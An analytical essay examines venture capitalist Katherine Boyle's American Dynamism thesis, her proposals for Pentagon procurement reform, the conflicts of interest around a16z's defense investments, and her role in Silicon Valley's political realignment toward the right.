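# Katherine Boyle on Silicon Valley's Political Realignment and Its Engagement with Washington

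## Boyle's argument that technologists should build for the country

Katherine Boyle is an American venture capitalist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley investment firm. Since 2022 she has argued that founders and engineers should work on national problems such as defense, manufacturing, housing and education, and that the technology industry and the federal government should stop avoiding each other. She calls this American Dynamism, a name that also covers the companies doing such work and the a16z practice that funds them, which she founded with her colleague David Ulevitch. Boyle spent four years as a reporter at The Washington Post, earned an MBA at Stanford and then became an investor at the venture firm General Catalyst. There she invested in the first funding round of Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and surveillance systems (Aleph, *Katherine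 Boyle*). Ulevitch announced her move to a16z in *Katherine Boyle* (2021).

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had worked together at the web browser company Netscape, founded the venture firm a16z in 2009 with a single $300 million fund. A venture firm raises money from outside investors, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and buys shares in young private companies. It gets the money back only when a company goes public or is bought, often a decade later. The firm usually charges a yearly fee of around 2 percent and keeps about a fifth of the profit. Most of the companies return little, so the result depends on a few very large winners. Horowitz (2024) recalls in *New Funds, New Era* that when a16z started, investors assumed only 15 companies in any year would reach $100 million in revenue, and that those 15 would produce nearly all of the industry's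 returns. This matters for everything Boyle proposes, because a venture investor can take on a national problem only where some company might become enormous by solving it.

### The 2022 thesis

In *Building American Dynamism*, Boyle (2022) starts from *The Decadent Society*, a book by the newspaper columnist Ross Douthat that described a stagnant America just before the pandemic. She agrees that public institutions have failed and lost the public's trust. Her main example is the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which she thinks damaged even the military, until then the most trusted part of the government. But she rejects the idea that technology has stagnated too. None of the six most valuable American companies in 1996 was a technology company, but by the time she wrote, all of the top six were. During the pandemic, Moderna produced a vaccine, and Amazon and Zoom kept daily life going.

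She then explains why the government cannot recover by itself. Able young people who would once have entered public service now join startups, a problem she dates to the 1970s, and officials gain nothing personally when a program succeeds. Companies already do some of the work of government. Uber and Lyft supplement public transport, and the data company Palantir works for the intelligence agencies. When cargo ships backed up outside the Port of Long Beach in late 2021, Ryan Petersen, the head of the freight company Flexport, took a boat out to look and then posted suggested fixes on Twitter. Boyle concludes that startups should take on such work deliberately, and that "Washington and Silicon Valley are going to have to become friends." She thinks the moment is right because private capital is plentiful and because officials who use good software at home have lost patience with the 20-year-old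 programs they use at work.

The success of technology companies is weak evidence that they can do the government's work. A high share price shows that investors expect profits, which for the largest technology companies come mostly from products like advertising, phones and cloud computing. It is little evidence that they could improve housing or schools. Boyle also writes that policy in Washington is not what drives American dynamism, yet the government plays a large part in her colleagues' favorite examples. In a 2025 conversation among the firm's partners, a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, Ulevitch praised the federal program that promised to distribute any Covid vaccine that a company could produce. Horowitz traced the American chip industry to the race to the moon, when the government told companies what kind of chip it would buy. In both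 cases a public buyer created the market for private inventors. These examples support Boyle's call for friendship better than her account of who drives progress.

### One trillion dollars against six trillion

Boyle argues that incentives are the root of the problem by comparing venture investment with war spending. She estimates that venture investors put roughly $1 trillion into American companies over two decades, while the War on Terror, including the failed attempt to build a state in Afghanistan, cost $6 trillion over the same period. She thinks the venture money achieved more because the people spending it had better incentives.

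The figures are imprecise. Three months later, in *The Case for American Seriousness*, Boyle put the war spending at "more than three times" the venture total, which suggests a venture total closer to $2 trillion than $1 trillion. She also attributed the entire $6 trillion to nation-building and did not mention the wider War on Terror.

Better figures would not fix the comparison. Venture money buys shares, which have a market value. War money pays for soldiers, fuel, hospital care and foreign police forces, and there is no market price for preventing an attack. Venture investors choose their problems and can abandon failing companies, so a few successes can make up for the losses. Politicians give an army its task, and nobody would judge an occupation only by its most successful provinces. Building a stable state in Afghanistan may simply be harder than building a software company, however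 the people attempting it are paid. A good part of the war money also went to private contractors working for profit, so the comparison hardly separates for-profit work from other work.

To support her argument, Boyle would need examples of the same job done under different incentives. She has one in space launch, where she says private companies overtook government agencies and brought down the cost of reaching orbit. This example supports the narrower claim that a company with its own money at risk can outdo a public agency on some engineering tasks, which does not obviously carry over to education or housing. The incentives she admires also reward financial return, so a national problem that nobody can get rich by solving will attract no venture capital, however badly the country needs it solved.

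### Why she rejects ESG, impact investing and "govtech"

Boyle insists on that limit. She rejects three labels that might seem to fit her work: ESG, impact investing and govtech. ESG, short for "environmental, social and governance", is a set of standards for judging companies on more than profit. In an interview with the economics blogger Noah Smith, Noahpinion's *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist* (2022), she traced the term to a 2005 United Nations conference with bankers and complained that ten people will define it in ten ways. Impact investing, as she describes it, is for companies whose returns fall below the usual threshold and which therefore need different investors. American Dynamism companies are supposed to meet that threshold. Her model is SpaceX, which was hard to build at first and later became one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Govtech means selling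 software that makes a bureaucracy slightly more efficient, an aim she considers too small.

Boyle's own label, American Dynamism, is not much more precise than ESG. She defines it as companies that "support the national interest" but leaves open who decides what that interest is. *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022), published at the launch of the practice, listed nine sectors, from aerospace to education. It also named companies already in the firm's portfolio, including Anduril and Flock Safety, which sells license-plate cameras to police departments and neighborhoods. According to Boyle, these companies all have the government as a customer or a competitor, and sometimes both. The emphasis has since shifted, as one might expect given how venture funds make money. Her current a16z biography, *Katherine Boyle*, describes the practice as backing companies in aerospace,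 defense, manufacturing and critical infrastructure, and no longer mentions housing or education.

The Nerd Reich's *Andreessen VC Pushes ‘American Dynamism’ Agenda* argues that it is contradictory for Boyle to attack government while investing in weapons for the government to buy. A milder reading of the 2022 thesis is that the state stays in charge of defense and policing but buys its tools from better suppliers. Even so, her firm profits when the state accepts her diagnosis of its failings, and that financial interest is relevant when judging the diagnosis.

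### What she means by "seriousness"

Boyle gave the argument a moral side in *The Case for American Seriousness*, which the journalist Bari Weiss published on April 18, 2022 in the newsletter that is now The Free Press. Boyle uses "seriousness" primarily to mean a founder's belief that they have an immense task nobody else can accomplish, along with the ability to accomplish it. She borrows H. R. McMaster's formula that deterrence is capability times will. Because the two multiply, a country with great capability and no will deters nobody, according to McMaster, a general and former national security adviser. Boyle thinks America has kept its capability while its institutions have lost their will. Her examples of unseriousness include closing public schools for two years and asking dictators for oil even though America invented fracking. Her remedy is to build new things without waiting for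 old institutions, a program she called neither red nor blue at the time.

When Smith pressed her to define seriousness, Boyle borrowed Justice Potter Stewart's remark about pornography, saying that people know it when they see it. She told Noahpinion that its opposite is irony rather than humor, meaning a culture that treats anyone who attempts something noble as naive or self-interested. This is a real insight about tone, but it makes the idea awkward to argue with. An investor who praises the kind of company she owns does have an interest, and pointing this out need not be cynical. One reader replied under the interview that venture capitalists don't build anything themselves and that capitalists made money by moving factories overseas. Boyle had conceded part of this, listing private equity's cost-cutting and a "largely absent technology sector" among the causes of industrial decline.

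Boyle also changes her diagnosis in the second essay. In January she argued that officials failed because nobody rewarded success, but in April she blamed a lack of institutional will. Incentives can be fixed by changing rules and promotions, while a lack of will requires changing a culture, which is slower and much harder to measure. Boyle told Smith that government needs a cultural shift more than new laws, but her evidence, that defense buyers do not get promoted for working with startups, again concerns incentives. The two accounts can be reconciled, since people tend to value what their employers reward, but she does not explain the connection.

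### How the Valley and Washington drifted apart

Defense money funded Silicon Valley's early growth, but Boyle says that venture firms then spent 20 or 30 years following a rule of "do not engage" with government. In the a16z conversation, she attributes this mainly to unfamiliarity. Boyle, who moved from Washington to California in 2014, said that anyone who rides the Metro in Washington sees men and women in uniform on their way to the Pentagon, while one could go a decade in Silicon Valley without seeing a uniform. She also blames *The Social Network*, the 2010 drama about the founding of Facebook, for teaching a generation of students that technology means software written in a dormitory. An earlier generation, that of the chip pioneer Robert Noyce, had worked with its hands and built physical things.

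She has also used the same film to explain nearly the opposite. In Acquired's *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022), she agreed that it had drawn in many would-be founders and said that the Valley's new appeal attracted people who would otherwise have gone into government, including the former teachers and defense officials who now start companies to work on national problems. An influence used to explain both the estrangement and its cure doesn't explain either very well, though the film may have had both effects.

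In the same 2025 conversation, Andreessen and Horowitz put more weight on politics. Andreessen described close cooperation from before the Second World War through the 1990s, and recalled a first sales call to the Pentagon for Netscape in 1994. He said that the Vietnam War left many universities and much of popular culture with the assumption that weapons work is evil, that the Iraq War then made people doubt the system that had started it, and that over the past 15 years political differences became moral ones. For Horowitz, the turning point was Project Maven, a Pentagon program to apply AI to drone footage. Google won a contract for it and withdrew after employees protested. Horowitz said Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described something like a revolt of the international AI community. Google has since returned to defense work.

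These explanations lead to different remedies. Introducing engineers to soldiers will help if they have simply never met one, but it will change few minds if they object to particular wars or uses of their work. Maven looks like the second case, because the protesters knew what the contract was for. Andreessen allowed that there were "serious and legitimate differences" of philosophy, but later dismissed the objections as emotional and thin. His evidence was an anecdote about a company whose staff protested against its work for the immigration authorities. The chief executive invited a former Obama administration official to explain border security, and three people came. The low turnout is evidence about one company's employees, but not about whether their objection was sound.

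Boyle herself supplies most of a more ordinary, financial explanation for why investors avoided defense and heavy industry. Consumer and business software offered them quick growth and few entrenched rivals, whereas companies in defense and heavy industry "go deeper down the J Curve", as she told Acquired, meaning that they lose more money for longer before any return arrives. SpaceX, for example, lost three rockets before the fourth one worked. Horowitz said in ITIF's *Investing in American Dynamism, With Ben Horowitz and Katherine Boyle* (2022), a think tank's podcast, that a new company also had no path to selling to the Pentagon. With easier money available elsewhere, investors had enough reason to stay away even without the influence of Vietnam or a film. A difference in outlook that Boyle described in the same podcast probably made matters worse. She said that venture investors think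 in decades and expect many winners, while members of Congress face elections that somebody must lose.

Boyle says the mood changed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a month after her thesis appeared. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that the war "changed everything about how young people think about the Department of Defense's work".

### From an essay to a fund

American Dynamism began as a practice inside a16z with no fund of its own. On April 16, 2024, Horowitz announced a $600 million fund for it, part of $7.2 billion that the firm had raised. *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025), the firm's own account, describes the idea spreading first as a meme and then as a movement. A second fund of $1.176 billion followed in January 2026 (Horowitz, 2026, *Why Are We Here?*).

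The near doubling came in a poor fundraising market. According to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026), American venture firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, down from $101.3 billion the year before. The practice's share of a16z's new money did not grow, however, staying at about 8 percent in both 2024 and the $15 billion raised for 2026. Fortune (2026) found the practice's allocation smaller than one might expect given the enthusiasm for defense technology, though a mature defense company could presumably also draw on the firm's $6.75 billion growth fund.

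The firm's ties to its customer have also grown closer. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* that Andreessen had joined the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. His firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps shape, and his financial disclosure remains sealed.

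## What Boyle wants changed in defense buying

The 2022 thesis called for Silicon Valley and Washington to become friends. In defense, that depends on what the Pentagon buys and from whom. Boyle thinks the Pentagon's buying habits keep new companies out even when soldiers want their products.

### Why startups get grants but few orders

Boyle told Noahpinion that contractors feared budget cuts after the Cold War ended, and that about half of them had merged or closed by 1996. Regulators seldom intervened, because the government expected larger companies to save money. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, opened a 2024 essay on the same problem with the "Last Supper", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). This was a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon officials warned contractors that many of them would not survive. The survivors are the defense primes, the few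 large contractors that hold most major weapons contracts. Boyle says they invest little in research and buy smaller companies more for their existing contracts than for good technology.

The Pentagon also buys slowly. In the a16z conversation, Boyle described five-year buying decisions and ten-year production cycles, and called the system "Soviet style". Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, explained in Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley warns the Pentagon* (2021) that a program can take more than three years to get from a draft budget to a contract, while a startup usually has enough cash for 18 to 24 months. A startup can build a working product, find a unit that wants it and still go bankrupt before the order arrives. People in the industry call this gap the "valley of death". A company crosses it when its product becomes a program of record, which has its own continuing line in the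 defense budget.

Boyle says procurement officers have little reason to bet on young startups, because doing so won't earn them promotions and could get them punished. She adds that Congress, which controls the money, sends them the same message.

Startups do get research grants. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that more than 2,500 businesses had won contracts that year through Small Business Innovation Research, a program for early development work. Boyle responds to such figures by saying she "can't think of 25 companies" on course to define their field. She compares the Pentagon to a "spray and pray" seed fund, which makes many tiny investments and hopes some succeed.

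Twenty-five out of 2,500 is 1 percent, which is less damning than it sounds because Boyle's own industry, venture capital, also earns nearly all its returns from a handful of companies. Seed investing works because investors later put far more money into the few companies that do well, and the Pentagon mostly doesn't do this. Stephens said that research and prototype money had never been easier to get, and a production contract had never been harder. The main problem is the lack of production orders, which cutting grants would not fix.

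### Bigger orders for fewer companies

In a December 2021 Twitter thread, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Time is running out for DoD with Silicon Valley* (2021), Boyle argued that the Pentagon should award production contracts, meaning orders for goods in quantity, to startups that have proved they can build. She also wanted it to reward procurement officers for working with such companies and to commit to the change for the long term. She said the contracts could start small, but by 2022 she was also saying that the Pentagon must "pick some big winners" and give them programs of record.

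She thought none of this needed new legislation, because the law already requires the Pentagon to prefer commercial technology. The evidence partly supports her. That preference dates from 1994, yet commercial products have made up only 16 to 20 percent of Pentagon contract spending since 2012, apart from two years of pandemic drug purchases. Madeline Hart reported these figures in Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform*. A 2025 executive order required officials to submit their non-commercial purchases for approval, and reviewers rejected less than 1 percent of them. Such weak enforcement looks like a problem of culture. Hart works for Palantir, which won a lawsuit over the same law and has an interest in stricter enforcement.

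The budget process is an obstacle as well as the culture. Acquisition Talk replied to Boyle's thread that even a $50 million award would only postpone the "valley of death". The company would wait two or three years for the Pentagon to set up a program, compete for it against a contractor like Lockheed, and then wait about two more years for the contract. Hart estimates that only a fifth of the money in any year is available for new purchases, since the rest is committed to existing programs. A procurement officer who wants to buy something new cannot use money that Congress has assigned to another program.

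Boyle's firm, a16z, has moved toward seeking policy changes. In 2022 she told Noahpinion that the firm was not lobbying, because lobbying means pushing for a change in policy. In the 2025 conversation, Ulevitch spoke of "changes we're pushing for", above all an end to judging bids by past performance, a practice that counts against any new company. Boyle said a bill from Senator Roger Wicker to remove the past-performance requirement from large contracts could be a "sea change", according to a digest of her September 2025 interview with the technology show TBPN.

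Several reforms have been adopted. Hart writes that the defense policy act for 2026 in effect requires the defense secretary to approve every non-commercial purchase. An executive order from April 2026 makes fixed-price contracts the default, so companies pay for their own overruns. Fiscal 2026, which ended in September, is the first full year of evidence on whether these rules work. In November, defense technology executives were still complaining about an "Industrial Age" bureaucracy, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *If you don't act now, it will be existential*.

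### Two warnings that capital would leave

In the 2021 thread, Boyle predicted that the Pentagon had "at most, two years" before founders walked away and private capital dried up. In the 2022 Noahpinion interview, she feared that capital and software talent would go elsewhere unless startups received production contracts and programs of record within 18 months. Both deadlines fell around the end of 2023. In *How to Win the Fight for America*, a speech that November, Boyle (2023) said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the first prediction "a moot point" within months.

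The dates fit this account poorly. Boyle later said the war had settled the matter, but she was still warning about capital leaving after it began. The Noahpinion interview in which she gave that warning discusses both the war and her April 2022 essay on seriousness. Perhaps she realized only in hindsight how much the war would change investors' minds.

Boyle's warnings that capital would leave unless real contracts arrived also turned out to be wrong. The contracts mostly did not arrive, but investors stayed. The Pentagon spent $856 million in 2023 on 99 leading startups, a group that excludes SpaceX, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Spending On Startups Doubles But Remains Scant Overall, SVDG Report Says*. *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling*, an academic critique of venture capital in defense, cites a 2024 count by Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks of $100 billion in some 2,000 deals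 since 2021. Gevalt (2022) had disputed Boyle's alarm at the time in *Fear Not the Demise of Venture Capital Funding for Defense*.

Investors have kept funding defense startups. Stanciuc puts venture investment in them at a record $49 billion in 2025, and CNAS (2026), a think tank, puts it at about $40 billion. By August 2026, 100 leading investor-backed security companies had raised $118 billion privately and received $16 billion in federal contracts over their lifetimes, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines*. Investors were evidently willing to fund companies through years of waiting. The CNAS article, by a venture investor, notes that people increasingly call the market overheated, which is nearly the opposite of what Boyle feared. Others still repeat her warning. The Cipher Brief's *A Bridge Too Small* predicts that the capital will dry up if the Pentagon does not learn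 to buy faster. Boyle also said that many startups would go out of business while waiting, but these totals do not show whether many did.

### Cheap weapons and Chinese factories

Boyle also wants the Pentagon to buy attritable systems, weapons cheap enough to lose in large numbers, such as low-cost drones. If a thousand-dollar drone can destroy a system worth hundreds of millions, the side with the expensive system loses far more in each exchange, and in a long war it may run out first. Air defense has a similar problem. Tugendhat points out in *The Economics of Victory in Ukraine and Defeat in Iran* that the United States has used $4 million Patriot interceptors against drones costing $20,000 to $50,000.

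Comparing the price of an interceptor with that of a drone can mislead, because the interceptor's value depends on what the drone would have hit. Four million dollars is cheap for saving a warship. Running out of interceptors is the greater danger, and the war with Iran supports Boyle on this point. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A shrinking weapons stockpile is testing the Pentagon’s sweeping new strategy* (2026) reports an estimate that the war cut the American stock of Patriot interceptors from 2,200 to fewer than 827. Replacing them could take three years or more. But the war relied more on precision munitions than on drones, so small drones like those used in the Ukrainian trenches would not have filled the gap, though cheaper missiles might. Castelion, a startup in a16z's portfolio, says its hypersonic missile, Blackbeard, could cost about $500,000, a tenth of the price of comparable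 weapons.

Boyle says Chinese companies supply drone parts to both sides in Ukraine, and that these orders have built up China's industrial base for three years while American factories had no comparable demand. This is a good reason to prefer production contracts to research grants, since companies don't learn mass production from a research grant.

Ulevitch said in the same conversation that American startups like Anduril need motors that come from China, and that China has barred three a16z companies from buying its batteries. Drones without Chinese parts will probably cost more. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a senator expected just over $1 billion to buy 300,000 small drones by next year. That is roughly $3,500 each, more than three times the price in Boyle's example.

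### How much money startups now receive

Startups' share of Pentagon contract money depends heavily on what one counts. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, ranks 100 leading investor-backed security companies, including 15 backed by a16z. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026) reports that federal agencies committed $4.3 billion to the 100 companies in fiscal 2025, up 22 percent. Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) puts their share of the Pentagon's contract money at 0.5 percent. Jeans, Stone and Brock, writing for Reuters, counted only contracts to defense firms and found that startups doubled their share to 1.3 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, while the prime contractors kept 92 percent.

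"Nontraditional" contractors received over $120 billion in fiscal 2025, but Hart notes that this category includes more than 90 percent of all contractors, so the total is a poor measure of what startups received. The 0.5 percent figure, on the other hand, probably misses some of the work startups do as subcontractors to the primes. Boyle says that companies founded since about 2021 are happy to work with the primes, which already hold contracts. In 2022 she had called the primes a "de facto oligopoly" that was crushing the Pentagon's ability to buy software from startups.

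The Pentagon began placing larger orders in 2026. The Army gave Anduril a ten-year, $20 billion agreement in March. Spread evenly, that is $2 billion a year, about three quarters of what all 100 companies on the list received from the Pentagon in fiscal 2025. In May the Pentagon announced arrangements with Anduril, Castelion and others, aiming to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles in three years. It also plans to order at least 500 Blackbeards a year.

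The older programs are still far bigger. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists $1.9 billion for munitions from new entrants and $40.6 billion for nine established missiles. It is also unclear whether the startups can deliver. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Castelion's chief executive, Bryon Hargis, expects "tremendous amounts of pain" in meeting the company's promises.

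### An investor's advice to her customer

Boyle stands to profit if the Pentagon takes her advice. According to her a16z biography, she invested early in Anduril and is a director of Hadrian, which builds automated machine shops. She is also a board observer at Castelion and at Saronic, which makes drone boats. A financial interest alone proves little, since people who know an industry well tend to work or invest in it.

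The content of her advice is more troubling. She asks the government to pick a few big winners, which are what venture funds depend on. She recommends "venture-backed startups", a category based on how companies raised money rather than how well their weapons work. Her predictions put pressure on the Pentagon because firms like hers control the capital she says will leave. If a weapon performs poorly after a large order, soldiers and taxpayers bear much of the harm, while investors who have already sold their shares keep their gains.

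Andreessen's seat on the Defense Policy Board brings this conflict into the Pentagon. The department announced his appointment on June 29, 2026, along with those of a chair, a vice chair and 12 other members, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). Members serve without pay and must give advice "free from conflict of interest", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. Responsible Statecraft criticized the board's industry ties in *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*.

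Federal law bars Andreessen from taking part in particular matters that affect his finances. Stanciuc finds no sign of impropriety but wonders what he could still advise on if he withdrew from every such matter. The larger gap in the rule is probably that it doesn't cover general advice. Andreessen could urge the Pentagon to buy more autonomous weapons without naming a company, and the advice would still help several companies that a16z partly owns.

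The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a historical objection in Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*. He accuses Andreessen and Horowitz of talking their book, or promoting what their firm already owns. He writes that early chip companies such as Fairchild began as subcontractors to large defense contractors. When they first went to Washington, they complained about capital gains taxes and did not present their business model as the key to American power. Startups therefore had a humbler place in the old alliance that a16z wants to restore. Farrell also warns against seeing only cynicism, because ideology also motivates Andreessen and Horowitz. The same caution should apply to Boyle, though her advice could be sincere and still be bad.

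Boyle argues that competition reduces waste and gives the military better equipment, so both investors and the country gain. The Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* adds that investors carry much of the early cost and risk. This is an advantage over cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a contractor's costs and pays a fee on top. The Pentagon spent $146 billion on such contracts in fiscal 2025, by Hart's count.

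The claim about competition is harder to sustain, because buying quickly often means buying without competition. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) found that in fiscal 2025, $97 billion went to companies that won at least 90 percent of their military contract money without competition, a rise of 57 percent. Startups can account for only a small part of that, but a policy of picking winners early could add to it.

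The two views of Boyle's advice can be tested once the military has placed its orders. If the advice serves the country, her companies should win open tests against both the primes and startups that a16z does not own, and their prices should stay low after the military comes to depend on them. a16z should also accept the cancellation of its own failing programs. If the advice mainly serves investors, prices will rise once rivals have gone, and weak programs will survive through political influence. Castelion's Blackbeard offers an early check, because Castelion has already named a price and Blackbeard must still pass the military's tests before the largest orders.

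## The tech industry's move to the right and Boyle's part in it

In 2022 Boyle said on ITIF's podcast that building was a political philosophy, neither red nor blue, and she told Noahpinion, "I don't work in policy". Less than three years later she gave the keynote at a conference on conservative technology policy and urged her industry to ally with social conservatives. In between, a group of well-known founders and investors, now often called the Tech right, moved openly toward the Republican Party.

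### How Boyle's public position changed

Boyle's conservative connections and her patriotism long predate the 2024 election. According to Wikipedia, she sent a cold email to the investor Peter Thiel while at Stanford and spent the summer of 2015 as an intern at Founders Fund, a venture firm he co-founded. She later hosted a release party for *Hillbilly Elegy*, the 2016 memoir by JD Vance, who was then working at another of Thiel's firms. In 2025 she recalled Vance as one of "only a handful of people saying these things in 2016 or 2017". When she pushed for the first investment in Anduril in 2017, she wrote a 16-page memo on just war theory, which considers when war is morally permissible.

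Her public language took longer to become partisan. In 2023 she gave an interview to New Founding, a Dallas company that runs a talent network and a venture fund. The topics included "The Vibe Shift" and "Beyond Right and Left", which suggests that she still did not see the change of mood as a swing between parties.

Her bosses, Andreessen and Horowitz, chose a side first, endorsing Donald Trump on their podcast in July 2024, just after he picked Vance as his running mate, CBS News reported. They planned to give their own money, not the firm's, according to Fortune (2024). Another a16z general partner, John O'Farrell, pledged his support to Kamala Harris, according to ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation?*, so the founders' endorsement is poor evidence of what any particular colleague thought.

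Boyle spoke at a Fortune conference on October 15, three weeks before the election. The magazine's account of her remarks mentions neither candidate, and a Democrat who favored rearmament could have agreed with everything she is reported to have said. She said people used to laugh her out of rooms when she asked whether a company sold to the Defense Department, but that one of her founders now says Xi Jinping sets their company's product strategy. She also warned that Russia and China can order their best engineers to work on weapons, while America has to persuade its own.

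By early 2025 Boyle was praising the new Trump administration. The published version of her keynote, excerpted in RealClearBooks' *The Great Tech-Family Alliance* (2025), opens with Trump's inaugural address and its references to Mars and splitting the atom. After "years of denigration by Washington", she found it refreshing to have an administration "focused on innovation".

### The family against the state

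Boyle gave that keynote, "Technology and the Family", on February 24, 2025 at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The journalist Gil Duran quotes long passages of it in The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government*. Boyle starts from the claim that "all of history is a war between the family and the state". She says authoritarian governments attack the family first, and her examples include the Soviet Union's removal of Christian imagery and the execution of Jesus while his mother watched. She thinks the state has been winning for decades. In her account, factories and then companies pulled parents out of the home during the 20th century, and two world wars destroyed millions of families while strengthening states.

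Business owners, social conservatives and foreign policy hawks once formed a tenuous alliance because they all opposed communism, and Boyle believes a new authoritarianism calls for a new alliance. In her view, technology companies can side with decentralized authority or with the state, as she says Big Tech did during Covid when it became the pawn of a "censorship apparatus". She considers the family and the early internet natural allies because no authority is more decentralized than the family, and the early internet prized decentralization too. Her practical proposals are more modest: more work from home, AI tutors for every child, and more online content that makes family life attractive.

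The history is the weakest part of the theory. Private employers drew parents into the factories, and, as Duran points out, governments responded with child labor laws and safety rules. The comparison between families and the internet is also loose. A social media platform with one owner and a billion users is far more centralized than most governments, whatever the internet's engineers believed in the 1990s. The remote work proposal also fits the theory badly, because most resistance to remote work comes from employers. Duran's example is Elon Musk, who has called working from home morally wrong.

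Boyle wanted social conservatives as allies, but several of them were unconvinced. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society that co-hosted the event, reports that its editor, Ari Schulman, asked her on stage about technology's record, since social conservatives had spent 15 years treating technology as the villain. Boyle replied that critics worry too much about digital products and too little about biological ones, which she said come from the biotech industry, not Silicon Valley. Her answer changed the subject, and Christine Rosen disputes the claim about Silicon Valley in her reply, *Look at what technologists do, not what they say* (2025), because startups that sell genetic screening of embryos do come from there.

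Rosen agrees with Boyle that officials overreached during the pandemic, above all by closing schools. But she thinks an unregulated technology market is the larger threat to American families, and she uses Boyle's firm, a16z, as evidence. In 2020 it invested $150 million in Roblox, a gaming platform where almost half the users are 13 or younger. Boyle had praised the online craft market Etsy as a way for mothers to earn money at home, and Rosen answers that the average seller there makes less than $3,000 a year. That average shows that few families could live on Etsy income, though it includes hobbyists and so doesn't show that Etsy fails the mothers who rely on it.

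Patrick Deneen, a political theorist who taught Boyle at Georgetown, objected that her remedies "ultimately rely upon the assistance of the very state" she denounces. Nadia Asparouhova, a writer on technology, argued in *How Silicon Valley can prove it is pro-family* that the real tension is between individual and collective ambitions. She wrote that her peers put off having children because they fear for their careers, not because a government makes them.

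Boyle had said something similar in the 2022 Noahpinion interview, where she said she wanted a culture that focused "less on the 'self' and more on the collective". She traced the problem to around 1973 and pointed to the end of the military draft, which she said had further stratified the country. Regretting the end of the draft is hard to reconcile with the view that the state has been at war with the family throughout history, because a draft is about as direct a claim as a state can make on a family's children.

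### Can the government be both enemy and customer?

The speech strengthens Duran's charge that Boyle attacks government while arming it. Her best available answer is her description of government as both customer and competitor. On this view, selling missiles to the army is consistent with competing with public schools. Many conservatives want a state that is strong abroad and limited at home.

This works as a description of her portfolio but not as a defense of the speech. A supplier can think its customer is slow, wasteful or badly run and still sell to it in good conscience. That is harder for a supplier who believes the customer is waging a "civilizational war" on families, particularly if she has just argued that states grow stronger through war. The split between foreign and domestic power also doesn't cover everything her firm owns. Flock Safety's license-plate cameras may well catch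 criminals, but they also give the state more power over the households Boyle wants to protect from it.

Boyle could say that she mainly opposes authoritarianism, which she called the family's greatest enemy in the speech. Arming a democracy against China would then protect families, and Duran's charge would be much weaker. But she would have to give up her claim about all of history and much of what she said about the American 20th century. The narrower argument would be easier to defend, and it would give the industry less reason to treat Washington as an opponent.

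Duran also overreaches when he reads the speech as a plan to replace elected government with rule by technology companies. The passages he quotes propose an alliance with families and a change in culture. A16z's summary of Boyle's interview on *The LaBossiere Podcast* in June 2025, four months after the speech, lists as topics how public service became "uncool", the collapse of civic duty and how technology can help rebuild trust in government. These topics are much closer to her 2022 thesis than the speech is. She seems to hold both views, and she chose the harsher one for a conservative audience.

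### Vance at the American Dynamism Summit

On March 18, 2025, three weeks after the family speech, Vice President Vance addressed a16z's annual American Dynamism Summit in Washington. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) mentioned greeting "Ben and Katherine" backstage, then discussed the quarrel between "techno-optimists" and populists in Trump's coalition, speaking as "a proud member of both tribes".

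Vance argued that the same policy had failed both groups. For 40 years, he said, leaders had assumed that rich countries could design products while poor ones made them. But the countries that made the products also became good at designing them, and cheap labor, whether overseas or from immigration, gave American firms less reason to innovate. As a result, workers lost their jobs and engineers lost their factories. Vance promised the builders in the audience lower taxes, fewer regulations and cheaper energy, and the populists tariffs and a crackdown on illegal immigration. These promises conflict because tariffs raise the price of imported parts, including the Chinese motors in American drones, but he did not dwell on this.

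Emma Green's New Yorker profile of Boyle, *Building Drones—for the Children?* (2025), opens with the summit's audience giving Vance a standing ovation. Green called the scene a snapshot of a "sometimes counterintuitive realignment" between Silicon Valley and the New Right. That October, Julia Black's New York Times profile, *The Tech Right Gets Its Own Phyllis Schlafly* (2025), compared Boyle in its title to the activist who led conservative women against the Equal Rights Amendment in the 1970s. AlterNet's *Right-wing techqueen launches 'moral crusade' to connect with 'MAGA land'* quotes Black as writing that Boyle's friendship with Vance had helped make her one of the industry's "most reliable conduits to the Trump administration".

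Neither the summit nor the friendship shows that Boyle changed any particular decision. Vance had been a venture capitalist, and the firm's founders had backed his ticket, so he had reason enough to attend. Her more distinctive contribution was probably to give investors and conservatives a shared vocabulary of nation, family and industry. Black credits her thesis with creating a new language of "patriotic investing" and inspiring imitation funds.

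### Why the leaders moved

Boyle's explanation for the industry's shift is patriotic and cultural. In a February 2026 conversation that a16z (2026) published, she still credited the war in Ukraine and recalled how saying "America" out loud had stunned Silicon Valley in 2022. This is a reasonable account of why engineers became willing to work on weapons, but it does little to explain why anyone would vote for Trump, since arming Ukraine was the Biden administration's policy.

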